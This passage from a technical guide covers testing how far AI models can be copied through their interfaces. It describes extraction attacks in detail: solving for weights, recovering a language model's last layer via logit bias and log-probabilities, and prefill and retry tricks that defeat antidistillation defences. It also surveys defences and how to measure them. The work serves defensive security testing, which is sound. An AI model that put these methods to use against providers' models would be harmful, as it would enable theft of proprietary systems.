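The original attacker trained on everything the teacher wrote, without cleaning it. Libon and colleagues gave the attacker a short clean-up program that collapses runs of the same character, deletes consecutive identical lines and reduces repeated phrases to one occurrence. The program needs no extra calls and no change to the interface. When the student trained on the cleaned answers, it finished above its undistilled accuracy at every setting in the usable range. The uncleaned answers had left it below that accuracy at the stronger settings.

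When GPT-4o mini marked nonsense tokens for deletion, in addition to the program's clean-up, the student lost accuracy at roughly the same rate as the teacher, so the provider was hurting its customers about as much as it hurt the copier. Discarding answers with the wrong final number helped only slightly, and discarding words to which the student assigned low probability made results worse when added to the basic program.

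In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness using the same defence, teacher and student but a different attack. Their attacker keeps every answer, but during training gives more weight to those it estimates would help the student more on a held-out set of problems. The student's accuracy on GSM8K was about 57% without the defence, 34% when it trained on the defended answers without weighting, and 52% with weighting. $Q$, $D$ and $P$ were identical in the 34% and 52% tests because the attacker sent no extra queries. A tester who states all three can therefore still greatly overstate the defence's resistance by training the student carelessly.

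Libon and colleagues next increased $Q$ while keeping $D$ at 5,231. When an answer was wrong, their attacker asked again up to twice before moving on. Without an increase in $Q$, these retries added little to the clean-up, partly because each one used a call that could have gone to a new problem. At the three weakest settings, doubling the calls to 10,462 let the student recover almost all the accuracy it would have had without the defence. The estimated damage ranged from about 40% to a few per cent, depending on the attacker's budget.

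Retrying works only if the attacker can tell that an answer is wrong. An attacker can do this on GSM8K because it comes with an answer key, but would have no equivalent when copying a model that writes marketing text.

More queries don't always help the attacker either. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised the budget from 100 to 10,000 queries for four extraction methods. The student's accuracy improved slightly with one method, stayed about the same with another and declined with the other two. An attacker who is allowed 10,000 queries can stop at 1,000, so a tester should report the best copy found at any budget up to $Q$, not just the one trained on the most data.

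Finally, Libon and colleagues changed the interface to allow prefill and had the attacker begin every answer with the word "First". With the same number of calls, this raised the student's accuracy by about another five percentage points. With the larger budgets, the student came close to full recovery across the whole usable range, including at settings where extra calls alone had not been enough. The teacher's predictions are often uncertain at the start of an answer, which makes it easier for the defence to alter the output. After a sensible first word, the predictions are more confident, so the same interference changes fewer of the words that follow.

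A provider could therefore test antidistillation sampling without prefill, get a good result, and deploy it behind an interface where a one-word prefill removes most of the protection. Libon and colleagues consider this worse than having no defense, because people who believe they are safe stop looking for protection. According to *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), most studies of such defenses still assume an attacker who makes only simple use of the answers.

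### The matched-utility budget

If doubling $Q$ can reverse a result, the assessor needs a basis for choosing $Q$. Libon and colleagues suggest basing it on how honest customers behave. A defence that spoils some answers makes customers ask again, and an attacker can be expected to ask again just as often. The matched-utility budget is therefore $D$ multiplied by the average number of calls an honest customer needs to get a correct answer to a prompt.

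Suppose a defended teacher solves eight out of ten problems on the first attempt and needs four attempts for each of the other two. An honest user makes $8 + 2 \times 4 = 16$ calls for ten problems, or 1.6 calls per problem. An attacker with 5,231 prompts should then get $1.6 \times 5{,}231$ calls, about 8,370. If the owner strengthens the defence and the average rises to 2.5 calls per problem, the attacker's budget should rise to about 13,080.

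On this budget, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings, where the defence damaged the teacher's answers most. Libon and colleagues estimated that curve from their results at fixed budgets instead of running it separately. They also counted only problems the teacher solved within 16 attempts, which were over 90% of the problems in the usable range, so the true budget is somewhat larger than the one they used.

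This reasoning stops a provider from assuming an attacker less persistent than its own customers, but it depends on customers noticing mistakes. A programmer whose code fails a test will try again, but someone who asks for a summary of a contract may never learn that it was wrong, and so not try again. The method also determines only the ratio of $Q$ to $D$. An honest user with 50 problems and a copier with 5,231 may retry equally often, but the copier sends about a hundred times as many calls, so a cap on total volume could stop the copier without affecting the honest user.

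### Choosing an attacker for a real assessment

Libon and colleagues offer three principles. One is that budgets should reflect what a realistic attacker could afford compared with the next-best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch, rather than the size of the dataset the tester happened to have. If a rival could build its own letter-sorter for $100,000 and calls to claims-sorter cost one cent each, it might rationally pay for up to ten million calls. The March test allowed 50,000, so the insurer would have to show that the recovered share had stopped rising by the 50,000th call.

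The interface profile should match the interface on which the defence will run. Any change to that interface calls for a new test, as the insurer's change did in April.

The remaining principle is that anyone proposing a defence should report results for several attackers instead of one. This also suits owners, because a customer who reads that the recovered share is 40% at 5,000 calls and 75% at 50,000 can judge which figure matters and see how quickly protection falls as calls increase.

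Libon and colleagues set out to show that conclusions depend on the attacker, which takes only one counterexample. Their evidence is much too limited to show how a commercial model would fare, because they tested one defence on one set of mathematics problems with small models, never varied $D$, and left out log-probabilities, tools and summarised traces. Liu and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on a larger teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, with 1,000 queries. The defence hindered a student trained with one extraction method, which expands a few starting questions through templates and follow-ups. It had little effect on a student trained directly on the teacher's answers, or on one that learned from comparisons between its own answers and the teacher's.

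The framework also leaves some decisions to the tester. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a serious attacker would probably follow the copying with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems and training rewards the correct attempts. In their small-scale experiment, this almost erased the effect of antidistillation sampling at low and mild strengths. The effect lasted only at a strength that also cut the teacher's score by 86%. A description of the attacker should therefore include any training that follows the copying.

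Oliynyk and colleagues would add what the attacker knows about the teacher's training data and architecture, which pre-trained model the student starts from, and whether the aim is to perform the task well or to reproduce the teacher's answers. If the owner uses a defence, the specification should also include what the attacker knows about it. For example, the attackers in Liu and colleagues' benchmark do not know the secret keys or the thresholds used to detect suspicious queries.

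### Facts to record before the test

An auditor can dispute $Q$, $D$ and the attacker's assumed knowledge, because they are judgements. The interface profile is factual, and usually only the organisation that runs the model knows all of it. Before the tester starts, its staff should write the profile down and check each entry against the live service, since documentation may describe an older version. For claims-sorter in March, the record might have looked like this.

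| Fact about the interface | Entry for claims-sorter |
|---|---|
| Model behind it | Version 1, with its content hash |
| Dates covered | From 1 March until the next change |
| Who can call it | Staff and outside users, under the same rules |
| Differences between accounts | None by age, price tier or region |
| What users can send | One letter per call; no earlier turns, files or tools |
| What users can set | Nothing; no temperature control and no prefill |
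| Effect of repeating a call | The same letter gets the same label |
| Processing before the answer goes out | Software converts the top score to a label; no filter or summary |
| What users get back | The urgency label, or an error message if the letter is blank |
| Reasoning traces, including encrypted ones | None |
| Limits on use | 2,000 calls a day per account; no check for one person holding several accounts |
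| Price | One cent per call |
| Defences that alter answers | None |
| Features built in but switched off | Log-probabilities; any engineer can turn them on |

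## Measuring how much of a model can be recovered through its interface

How a tester should try to copy a model depends largely on what its interface returns. If the interface returns precise numbers, such as probabilities, the tester may be able to calculate some of the model's parameters using algebra. If it returns only words or labels, the tester has to train a student model on the answers and measure how well it performs. An interface that returns numbers needs both tests, because a student model also learns more from probabilities than from labels alone.

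### Solving for the parameters of a small model

Logistic regression is a common model for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, and an attacker can copy it exactly. The model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b)}}$$

With $d$ weights and one constant, there are $d + 1$ unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that rearranging the formula gives a linear equation:

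$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The attacker chose the inputs and the interface returned $p$, so only the weights and the constant are unknown. Each query gives one equation, so $d + 1$ queries are enough as long as no equation follows from the others. For example, a model with two inputs takes three queries.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
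|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | $b = 0$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1 + b = 1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | -2 | $w_2 + b = -2$ |

The constant is 0, the first weight is 1 and the second is -2. The attacker can now calculate the answer for an input nobody has sent. At (1, 1) the total is -1, which gives a probability of 0.269.

Tramèr and colleagues did this to models trained on a range of public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The number of queries depends only on the number of input features, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a hundred. The attack also worked on Amazon's live service, against models the researchers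 had trained in their own accounts. Copying one of these, which recognised handwritten digits, took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

Returning only the label and hiding the probabilities makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, though for some kinds of model they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

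The same algebra can recover part of a much larger model. Suppose the insurer's engineer had left the downloaded open-weight model unchanged and trained only a new last layer on top of it, a common shortcut. An attacker who guessed which model the insurer had downloaded could run it privately and compute the numbers that enter the last layer. Recovering that layer is then a logistic regression problem with several labels. If 2,048 numbers enter the layer and the interface exposes log-probabilities, as few as 2,049 letters could be enough to solve it. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2021 attack of this kind, by Zanella-Béguelin and others, on models with a public body and a private last layer. The parent model's name is useful to an auditor, but in this case it would also save an attacker from having to guess.

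### Why a language model's scores reveal its last layer

The attacker usually can't compute the numbers that enter the last layer of a commercial language model, because the rest of the model is secret too. Carlini and colleagues managed without them by counting independent lists of scores, and a little matrix algebra shows why the count stops at the model's width. Write $g$ for the $h$ hidden numbers that a prompt produces and $W$ for the last layer's matrix, so that the scores are $z = Wg$. If the attacker sends $n$ prompts and sets the resulting lists of scores side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$, then

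$$Q = WH$$

where the columns of $H$ are the hidden numbers for each prompt. The attacker sees only $Q$.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, and $W$ has only $h$ columns, so the rank of $Q$ can't exceed $h$ however many prompts the attacker sends. In practice, the rank reaches $h$ with enough varied prompts.

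Rounding complicates the count because its tiny errors make every list look slightly independent of the rest. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives the size of each. Directions caused by rounding are much smaller than genuine ones, so the width is the number of directions before the sizes suddenly drop. For five of six open models, the measured width was within one of the published width. The attack gave 757 for the exception, GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768. The researchers then found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

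The same decomposition, $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$, also yields the weights in a scrambled form, because

$$U\Sigma = WG$$

for some unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. No query can reveal $G$ completely. A model with last layer $WG$ and hidden numbers $G^{-1}g$ produces exactly the same scores as the original, since $WG \cdot G^{-1}g = Wg$. Knowing how transformers are built narrows the possibilities for $G$ but still leaves infinitely many. A tester who works for the owner has the real $W$, so can solve for the best $G$ and measure the remaining error. On the six open models this error was at most 0.0006, while a randomly initialised matrix would have given about 0.02.

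The rank argument works only if the model produces more scores than it has hidden numbers, as language models do. Claims-sorter returns one of a few labels, so even a full set of log-probabilities would not reveal its width.

### From log-probabilities to scores, and what it cost

The attacker first has to rebuild the full lists of scores from the few log-probabilities that the interface returns. A token's log-probability is its score minus an amount that is the same for every token in that answer, so subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the unknown amount. The attacker picks the likeliest token as a reference, $R$, and adds a large bias $B$ to another token, $i$, to push it into the top few. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that come back,

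$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

For example, with a bias of 20 and log-probabilities of -0.1 for token $i$ and -2.4 for the reference, the difference in scores is $2.3 - 20 = -17.7$. An interface that returns five tokens gives four such differences per query, because the reference takes one place. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 25,000 queries per prompt, and the attacker needs at least $h$ prompts. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because slightly more than $h$ tokens per prompt are enough.

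With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five models that the company was selling on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
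| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The information did not stay secret, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries.

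These prices no longer apply, because OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the disclosure. In 2023, before the attack, OpenAI had already stopped giving customers log-probabilities for the text of their own prompts. Access to those would have made the attack even cheaper. Carlini and colleagues had suggested refusing any request that used both a bias and log-probabilities, or replacing the bias with a list of tokens the model must not use.

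Removing log-probabilities but keeping the bias would not have stopped the attack. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model just starts to choose it, and the bias needed shows how far the token's score was below the top score. The most precise version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available.

An owner can check for this weakness with little effort, because it already knows the true width and only has to test whether an outsider could find it. If the interface offers neither a bias nor log-probabilities, the owner should report only that in the test report, since claiming that nobody can recover the weights is a much stronger statement. Carlini and colleagues thought that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak scores.

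### Why the tester has to settle for an approximate copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for many kinds of network, an attacker cannot recover an exact copy of the weights from questions and answers alone. In a common type, for instance, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron and halving all those leading out leaves every answer unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell which version the owner has.

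An attacker's best possible result is functional equivalence, a copy that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues recovered two-layer networks this way, but they also proved that this is hard for some networks. A network can give the same output on almost all inputs and a different one only for a rare combination, which an attacker has to find by trial and error. If each input can take 256 values, like the brightness of a pixel, a two-layer network only nine neurons wide can require on the order of 17 million queries. Checking for equivalence is also hard, because no efficient general method is known for deciding whether two networks always behave alike, even with both sets of weights.

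A tester therefore trains a student and measures its behaviour on a sample of inputs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Extraction Defence Testing* similarly describes the work as simulating an extraction attack and measuring how much of the model's functionality the attacker replicates.

### The copying test, step by step

The tester first records the query budget, data budget, interface profile, student model, training method and measure of success. *ReAD* (2026), a study of how to distil chosen abilities efficiently, is an example of a well-controlled comparison, although it is not about security. It compares several ways of distilling a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. Every method starts from the same student, uses the same training recipe, and trains on either 20 million or 150 million tokens.

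The query budget should count every call the attacker would have to make, including exploratory ones. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) tests an attack on adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a larger model. The attack first queries the adapter to work out its structure, then trains a copy with the same structure. The researchers expected this to take at least 30% fewer queries than plain distillation, but the reduction disappeared when they included the queries from the first stage.

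Before collecting any answers, the tester sets aside the inputs for the final test. *ReAD* also reserves a tenth of the remaining data for decisions made during the extraction, such as which abilities to spend the budget on, so that the final test items don't influence them. The tester will later need the teacher's answers to the test items to measure agreement, but those calls are part of the measurement and don't count as the attacker's.

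The tester then collects the answers through an ordinary customer account, since an internal connection may skip filters and limits that a real attacker would face. *ReAD* trains student models on three kinds of material from the teacher: final answers, answers with the reasoning that led to them, and token-by-token scores. The tester should try the most detailed kind the interface offers and save everything the interface returns, along with each prompt, the time and the model version.

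Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the tester trains several students with different random seeds. *ReAD* trains three and reports their average and spread. If three students score 61%, 64% and 67%, the average of 64% describes a typical attempt. But an attacker would train all three and keep the best, so the best student matters more for a security claim. The tester should pick it using the reserved data, because the highest score on the final test may be due to luck.

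Next, the tester scores the teacher and the students on the unseen items under the same rules. A student may solve a mathematics problem but keep writing without stating the result. The experiments in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* handled this by adding the opening of a "Final Answer" line to the student's output and letting the student generate 32 more tokens. Without that step, some students would have scored zero on problems they could solve, and the teacher would have looked better protected than it was.

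The last step is to score students that were not trained on the teacher's answers, including the original student before distillation. It is also worth training a control student by the same method on answers from another source, such as a public dataset. Some of the improvement after distillation comes from learning the format of the test, which the control student also learns. If the control scores nearly as well as the copy, the teacher's answers gave the attacker little that was not already available elsewhere.

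### Accuracy, agreement and recovered share

Suppose the test has $n$ items, $x_1$ to $x_n$, with correct answers $y_1$ to $y_n$. Let $S$ be the student and $T$ the teacher, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Following the definitions in Jagielski and colleagues,

$$\text{accuracy}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = y_i]$$

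$$\text{agreement}(S, T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = T(x_i)]$$

A copy that agrees closely with an imperfect teacher has to repeat the teacher's mistakes, so high agreement conflicts with high accuracy. Accuracy matters to someone who wants a free substitute for the product, while agreement matters to someone who wants to test attacks on the copy before using them on the teacher. The closer the agreement, the more likely it is that an input that works against the copy will also work against the teacher.

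If $a_T$ is the teacher's accuracy, $a_0$ the untrained student's and $a_S$ the trained student's,

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{a_S - a_0}{a_T - a_0}$$

If a teacher answers 80% of the test items correctly and a student answers 40% before training and 64% afterwards, training has closed 24 points of the 40-point gap, so the recovered share is 60%. If a control student trained on public answers had reached 58%, the share would still be 60%, but 18 of the 24 points would have been available without querying the teacher. The report should give all four scores so that readers can see this.

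Recovered share is a poor guide to agreement. Suppose the teacher gets 800 of 1,000 test items right and the student gets 640 right. If the student is right only where the teacher is right, and repeats the teacher's answer on all 200 of its mistakes, they agree on 840 items. At the other extreme, the student is right on all 200 items the teacher gets wrong, and they agree on only 440. In this example, a recovered share of 60% is compatible with any agreement from 44% to 84%, so a tester has to measure both.

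An agreement figure should also be read against a floor and a ceiling. If claims-sorter labels 70% of letters "routine", a program that always answers "routine" agrees with it on 70% of letters without learning anything. The ceiling may be well below 100%. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all of the original's training data and training settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original on only 93.4% of inputs. An owner can estimate the ceiling for its own model by training it twice with different seeds and measuring how often the two versions agree. If they agree on 93% of items, a student that reaches 90% is very close to the best copy that training could produce.

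The choice of inputs also matters. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement separately on inputs that resembled the training data and on inputs drawn at random from everything the model would accept. The insurer might care mainly about ordinary letters, while a fraudster would be more interested in unusual ones.

Two long answers almost never match word for word, so testers have to measure agreement on something they can compare, such as a final number or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

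### How precise the numbers are

A test uses a sample of inputs, and another sample would have given a slightly different result. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen items, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 80% agreement on 1,000 items, this comes to $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000} \approx 0.025$, or about 2.5 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 77.5% and 82.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

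Recovered share is less precise because it combines three measured scores and divides by the gap between two of them. In the example above, each point of error in the trained student's score changes the share by 2.5 points. If the three scores came from separate samples of 1,000 items, the margin of error on the 60% would be about nine points either way. The margin is usually somewhat smaller when the models answer the same items, because a hard set of questions lowers all their scores together. Even so, an owner with a limit of 65% could not safely conclude from a result of 60% on 1,000 items that the true share was below the limit.

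This margin covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. Training students with different seeds adds further variation. In the example with scores of 61%, 64% and 67%, the recovered share ranges from 52.5% to 67.5%.

### Results that mislead

Testing with a weak student can easily understate the risk, even when the measurement is precise. If the student is too small to learn what the teacher can do, the recovered share will be low even if the teacher is poorly protected. The tester should use the strongest open-weight model that the assumed attacker could afford to train, and preferably a second one from another family. *ReAD* repeats its main experiment with Qwen models, distilling a 72-billion-parameter model into a 14-billion-parameter one.

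When the student starts out almost as strong as the teacher, small changes in its score have a large effect on the recovered share. If the student starts at 76% and the teacher scores 80%, each point of improvement adds 25 percentage points to the share, and chance could push it above 100%. Harder test items may widen the gap. If they don't, the raw scores are more informative than the share.

Test items that the student has already seen can make it look like a better copy than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test letters were also among the prompts the tester sent to claims-sorter, and the student memorised their labels. If it agrees with the teacher on 75% of the other 800 letters, the measured agreement is $(200 + 600)/1000 = 80\%$, although on new letters it would be 75%. Removing exact duplicates may not be enough for an insurer, since many letters follow the same template. With public benchmarks,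 the student's developer may have already trained it on the questions and answers, which would raise the untrained score and shrink the gap that the recovered share measures. Private items, or items written after the student's release, avoid this problem.

A result on one narrow benchmark is weak evidence about a model with many uses. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) tried to predict how distillation would change two small Gemma models. For mathematics and code, the best formula used only the ratio of training tokens to distinct tokens, which measures how often training reused the same material. Question answering needed a different formula that used both the amount of training and the amount of distinct data. The experiments were small, with at most 158,000 distinct tokens, so the formulas may not hold for large models, but the difference between them is a good reason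 not to assume that a result for mathematics also applies to question answering.

Averages across benchmarks can hide the same problem. If a student recovers 95% of the teacher's ability in mathematics and 25% of its ability in law, the average is 60%, but an owner whose customers pay for mathematics has lost nearly all of what they sell. *ReAD* tests eight abilities, and a security test that covered as many should report each separately.

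Testing with too few queries also makes a model look safer than it is. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters. With 1,112 queries, their copy agreed with it on 98.2% of ordinary test items but only 94.3% of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%. A tester who stopped at 1,112 queries and checked only random inputs would have reported that about 6% of the model's answers were safe from copying.

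Realistic attack budgets can be large. Jagielski and colleagues considered an attacker who used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images to copy a classifier trained on a billion private images. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* found that earlier tests of defences that alter answers based both the query budget and the training budget on the size of the benchmark, and sent each prompt once. More rounds of training on the same answers do not replace more answers, so a test report should include both the number of distinct answers and the amount of training.

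### The extraction test in the OWASP guide

A company that would rather follow a published procedure than design its own could use the AI Testing Guide from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free resources on software security. The guide is an incubator project led by Matteo Meucci and Marco Morana. Its repository lists 32 tests, including an application test for extraction, AITG-APP-09, "Testing for Model Extraction". Separate tests cover membership inference, inversion attacks and theft of a model during development.

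*owasp-ai-testing*, by the GitHub user mastepanoski, summarises the guide for use by AI agents that carry out security tests, and dates version 1 to November 2025. In this summary, AITG-APP-09 tests whether systematic queries can reconstruct a model's architecture, weights or decision boundaries (the points at which its answer changes from one label to another). The tester maps those boundaries, tries to clone the model by distillation, looks for log-probabilities and confidence scores in the responses, and checks whether error messages reveal details of the architecture and whether rate limits can stop an extraction attempt.

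The summary mentions no query budget, student model or score. One of its signs of failure is that the model's responses "enable behavioral cloning", which every useful model's responses do to some extent. Two competent testers could therefore follow these steps on the same model and reach opposite verdicts. Anyone relying on the summary's details should first check them against OWASP's own text, because mastepanoski counts 44 tests but the repository has 32. One of the remedies is differential privacy in the model's outputs, but NIST warns that differential privacy does not guarantee protection against extraction.

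The steps are still useful as a checklist, particularly those on error messages and rate limits, which a tester focused on training students could easily overlook. The insurer's tester could go through them first, correct the interface profile if anything unexpected turns up, and then run the copying test. If the insurer tells a customer that claims-sorter passed AITG-APP-09, it should also give the two budgets, the student it used, the recovered share and the agreement.

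## Whether altering a model's answers prevents copying

If a model is easy to copy, its owner can try changing its answers so that they still help customers but are less useful for training a copy. Claims-sorter leaves little room for this because it returns one label per letter, and the insurer could alter that only by giving some customers the wrong label. The owner of a model that writes text has more options, because many wordings and explanations can lead to the same correct answer.

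Customers and copiers usually receive the same text, so altering the answers is worthwhile only if it hinders copiers more than customers. The tests described here mostly use mathematics problems and student models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Nine defences under the same conditions

In March, Jiang (2026) compared nine versions of these defences in *DistillGuard*. A teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, programming and open-ended requests. Jiang applied each defence to the saved answers and trained a fresh Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student on each altered set.

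In three versions, another model paraphrased every answer, each time more freely. Three more versions replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the correct answers with plausible wrong ones. The others either returned the final answer without the reasoning or cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

Jiang measured the effect on the copier as distillation effectiveness (DE) and the effect on customers as distillation cost (DC):

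$$\text{DE} = \frac{\text{student's score with the defence}}{\text{student's score without it}} \qquad \text{DC} = 1 - \frac{\text{teacher's score with the defence}}{\text{teacher's score without it}}$$

A good defence would have low values of both. On 500 mathematics problems, the student scored 67.8% without any defence and the teacher 78.4%.

| Defence | Student's score | DE | DC |
|---|---|---|---|
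| Freest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Cut-off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 0.46 | 0.84 |

With 500 problems, the margin of error on each student's score is about four points, so only removing the reasoning had a clear effect. None of the defences changed the students' programming scores much, but the freest paraphrasing broke enough code to cut the teacher's score by almost 12%. Jiang concluded that defences of this kind are generally insufficient. A paraphrase that keeps the answer correct and the meaning intact also seems to preserve what students learn from.

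Removing the reasoning from the teacher's finished answers cut the teacher's own score to 12.6%, although it should have left the final answers unchanged. The removal step may have lost or damaged many final answers. If so, the student's low score doesn't show what withholding the reasoning would achieve by itself.

Unlike recovered share, DE also ignores what the student could do before distillation. If this student had started at 65%, a defence that prevented all learning would still have a DE of 0.96. Jiang's table omits the starting score, so the values near 1 could mean either that the defences failed or that the student had little left to learn.

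Jiang's attacker sent each prompt once and trained on the answers it received. Stronger attackers can always do the same, so a defence that fails against this attacker also fails against them. Stopping this attacker is the easiest test, and passing it doesn't show that a defence would stop stronger ones.

### Rewriting designed to harm the student

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, got much stronger results by choosing the rewriting instruction for its effect on students. An assistant model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote each of the teacher's reasoning traces. To find the best instruction, the researchers had another model propose candidates, trained small stand-in students on text rewritten under each, and favoured the candidates that lowered the students' scores most.

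On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama-3.2-3B student scored 8.6% when trained on the rewritten traces, compared with 57.7% when trained on the originals. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the assistant corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. This teacher had only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the assistant. The owner of a leading model would have no stronger model to correct its mistakes.

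Ma and colleagues also tested two adaptive attackers. One paraphrased the traces before training, and the other gave extra weight to the most informative steps. Both produced worse student models than an attacker who did neither.

Allouah and colleagues later looked at the rewritten GSM8K training data that Ma and colleagues had published. The median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two, and 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer, so most of the rewriting was deletion. Ma and colleagues had required the rewritten reasoning to keep its quality, but their search scored instructions only on how badly the student models did, and instructions that delete the reasoning score very well. The deletion also explains why paraphrasing didn't help the attacker, since a paraphraser cannot restore missing steps. Customers who wanted an explanation would also lose it.

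### Deleting only some of the reasoning

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less drastic defence, called TARS, which removes a few steps and leaves the rest readable. The paper examines whether copiers can recognise defended answers, since a copier who can may discard them or ask again. Antidistillation sampling, which shifts the teacher's word choices towards harmful ones, is easy to recognise. In the study, its traces had about 600 repeated tokens each, and about 59% of the text had no meaning.

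TARS scores each sentence by how much later parts of the trace depend on it. It then deletes up to a chosen number of sentences, starting with those that express doubt, make plans or check earlier work. It keeps the problem statement and the final answer. Student models learned less as the number of deletions rose. A comparison condition deleted random sentences to test whether the choice of sentence mattered.

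TARS never changes the final answer, so the teacher's measured accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 88.9% at every setting. An AI judge that rated the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness gave them 4.89 when undefended, 4.68 with up to five deletions, 3.12 with up to ten and 1.06 with up to thirty. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this loss to customers. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where a defended model's answers stay correct but its reasoning becomes incoherent.

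TARS avoids the repetition that makes antidistillation sampling noticeable, but it is easier to detect by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. Even the five-deletion setting raised perplexity by 65% on GSM8K, while antidistillation sampling lowered it slightly. TARS withstood an attacker who asked each question four times and kept the longest answer, but a model that fills in missing steps would be a harder test.

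### Retraining the teacher or mixing its predictions

Antidistillation sampling runs a second model alongside the teacher for every word. An owner can avoid this extra computation by building the defence into the teacher beforehand. DOGe, a 2025 method that Allouah and colleagues summarise, retrains the teacher's final layer to make the teacher's predictions differ as much as possible from a stand-in student's. The owner must then retrain the teacher to change the strength of the defence.

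*Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) tests DOGe on Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model's answers grew from an average of 247 tokens to 1,465, mostly because they degenerated towards the end. At the strongest setting short of collapse, a student model still reached 91% accuracy by learning from the intact opening of each answer, so a copier could ignore the long, broken endings that customers had to put up with.

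Dao and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and train a small add-on that adjusts its score for every possible next word:

$$z_{\text{defended}} = z_{\text{teacher}} + \delta A$$

$A$ is the adjustment and $\delta$ is its strength, from 0 to 1, which the owner can change at any time. During training, one objective keeps the adjusted predictions close to the teacher's own. Another pushes them towards the predictions of a stand-in student that the researchers have made slightly worse at imitation. Both objectives compare only likely words, which helps keep the text fluent. Dao and colleagues measured the teacher's accuracy, the student's accuracy and fluency. They reported that imitation was much less successful and that quality was nearly the same as the original. They designed the add-on to work against an attacker who simply trains on the traces.

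Another approach mixes the teacher's predictions with a weaker model's as it writes. Allouah and colleagues call their version Product-of-Experts. For each possible next word,

$$p_{\text{defended}} \propto p_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma} \times p_{\text{weak}}^{\,\gamma}$$

Suppose only two words are possible, the teacher gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the weaker model gives them 20% and 80%. At $\gamma = 0.65$, the defence lowers the teacher's probability for the first word to about 40%. It hardly changes words that are likely under both models, so it mostly removes information that is in the teacher but not in the weaker model. On GSM8K, the teacher's accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. Generation took 1.6 times as long, compared with 2.9 times for antidistillation sampling, and the reasoning stayed easier to check.

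These methods all change the text. For interfaces that return log-probabilities, Fang and colleagues proposed a learned transformation of those scores. *Antidistillation is Cheap* describes it as reducing how much the scores reveal about the input. An owner who doesn't need to offer log-probabilities can switch them off.

### Students that select what they learn from

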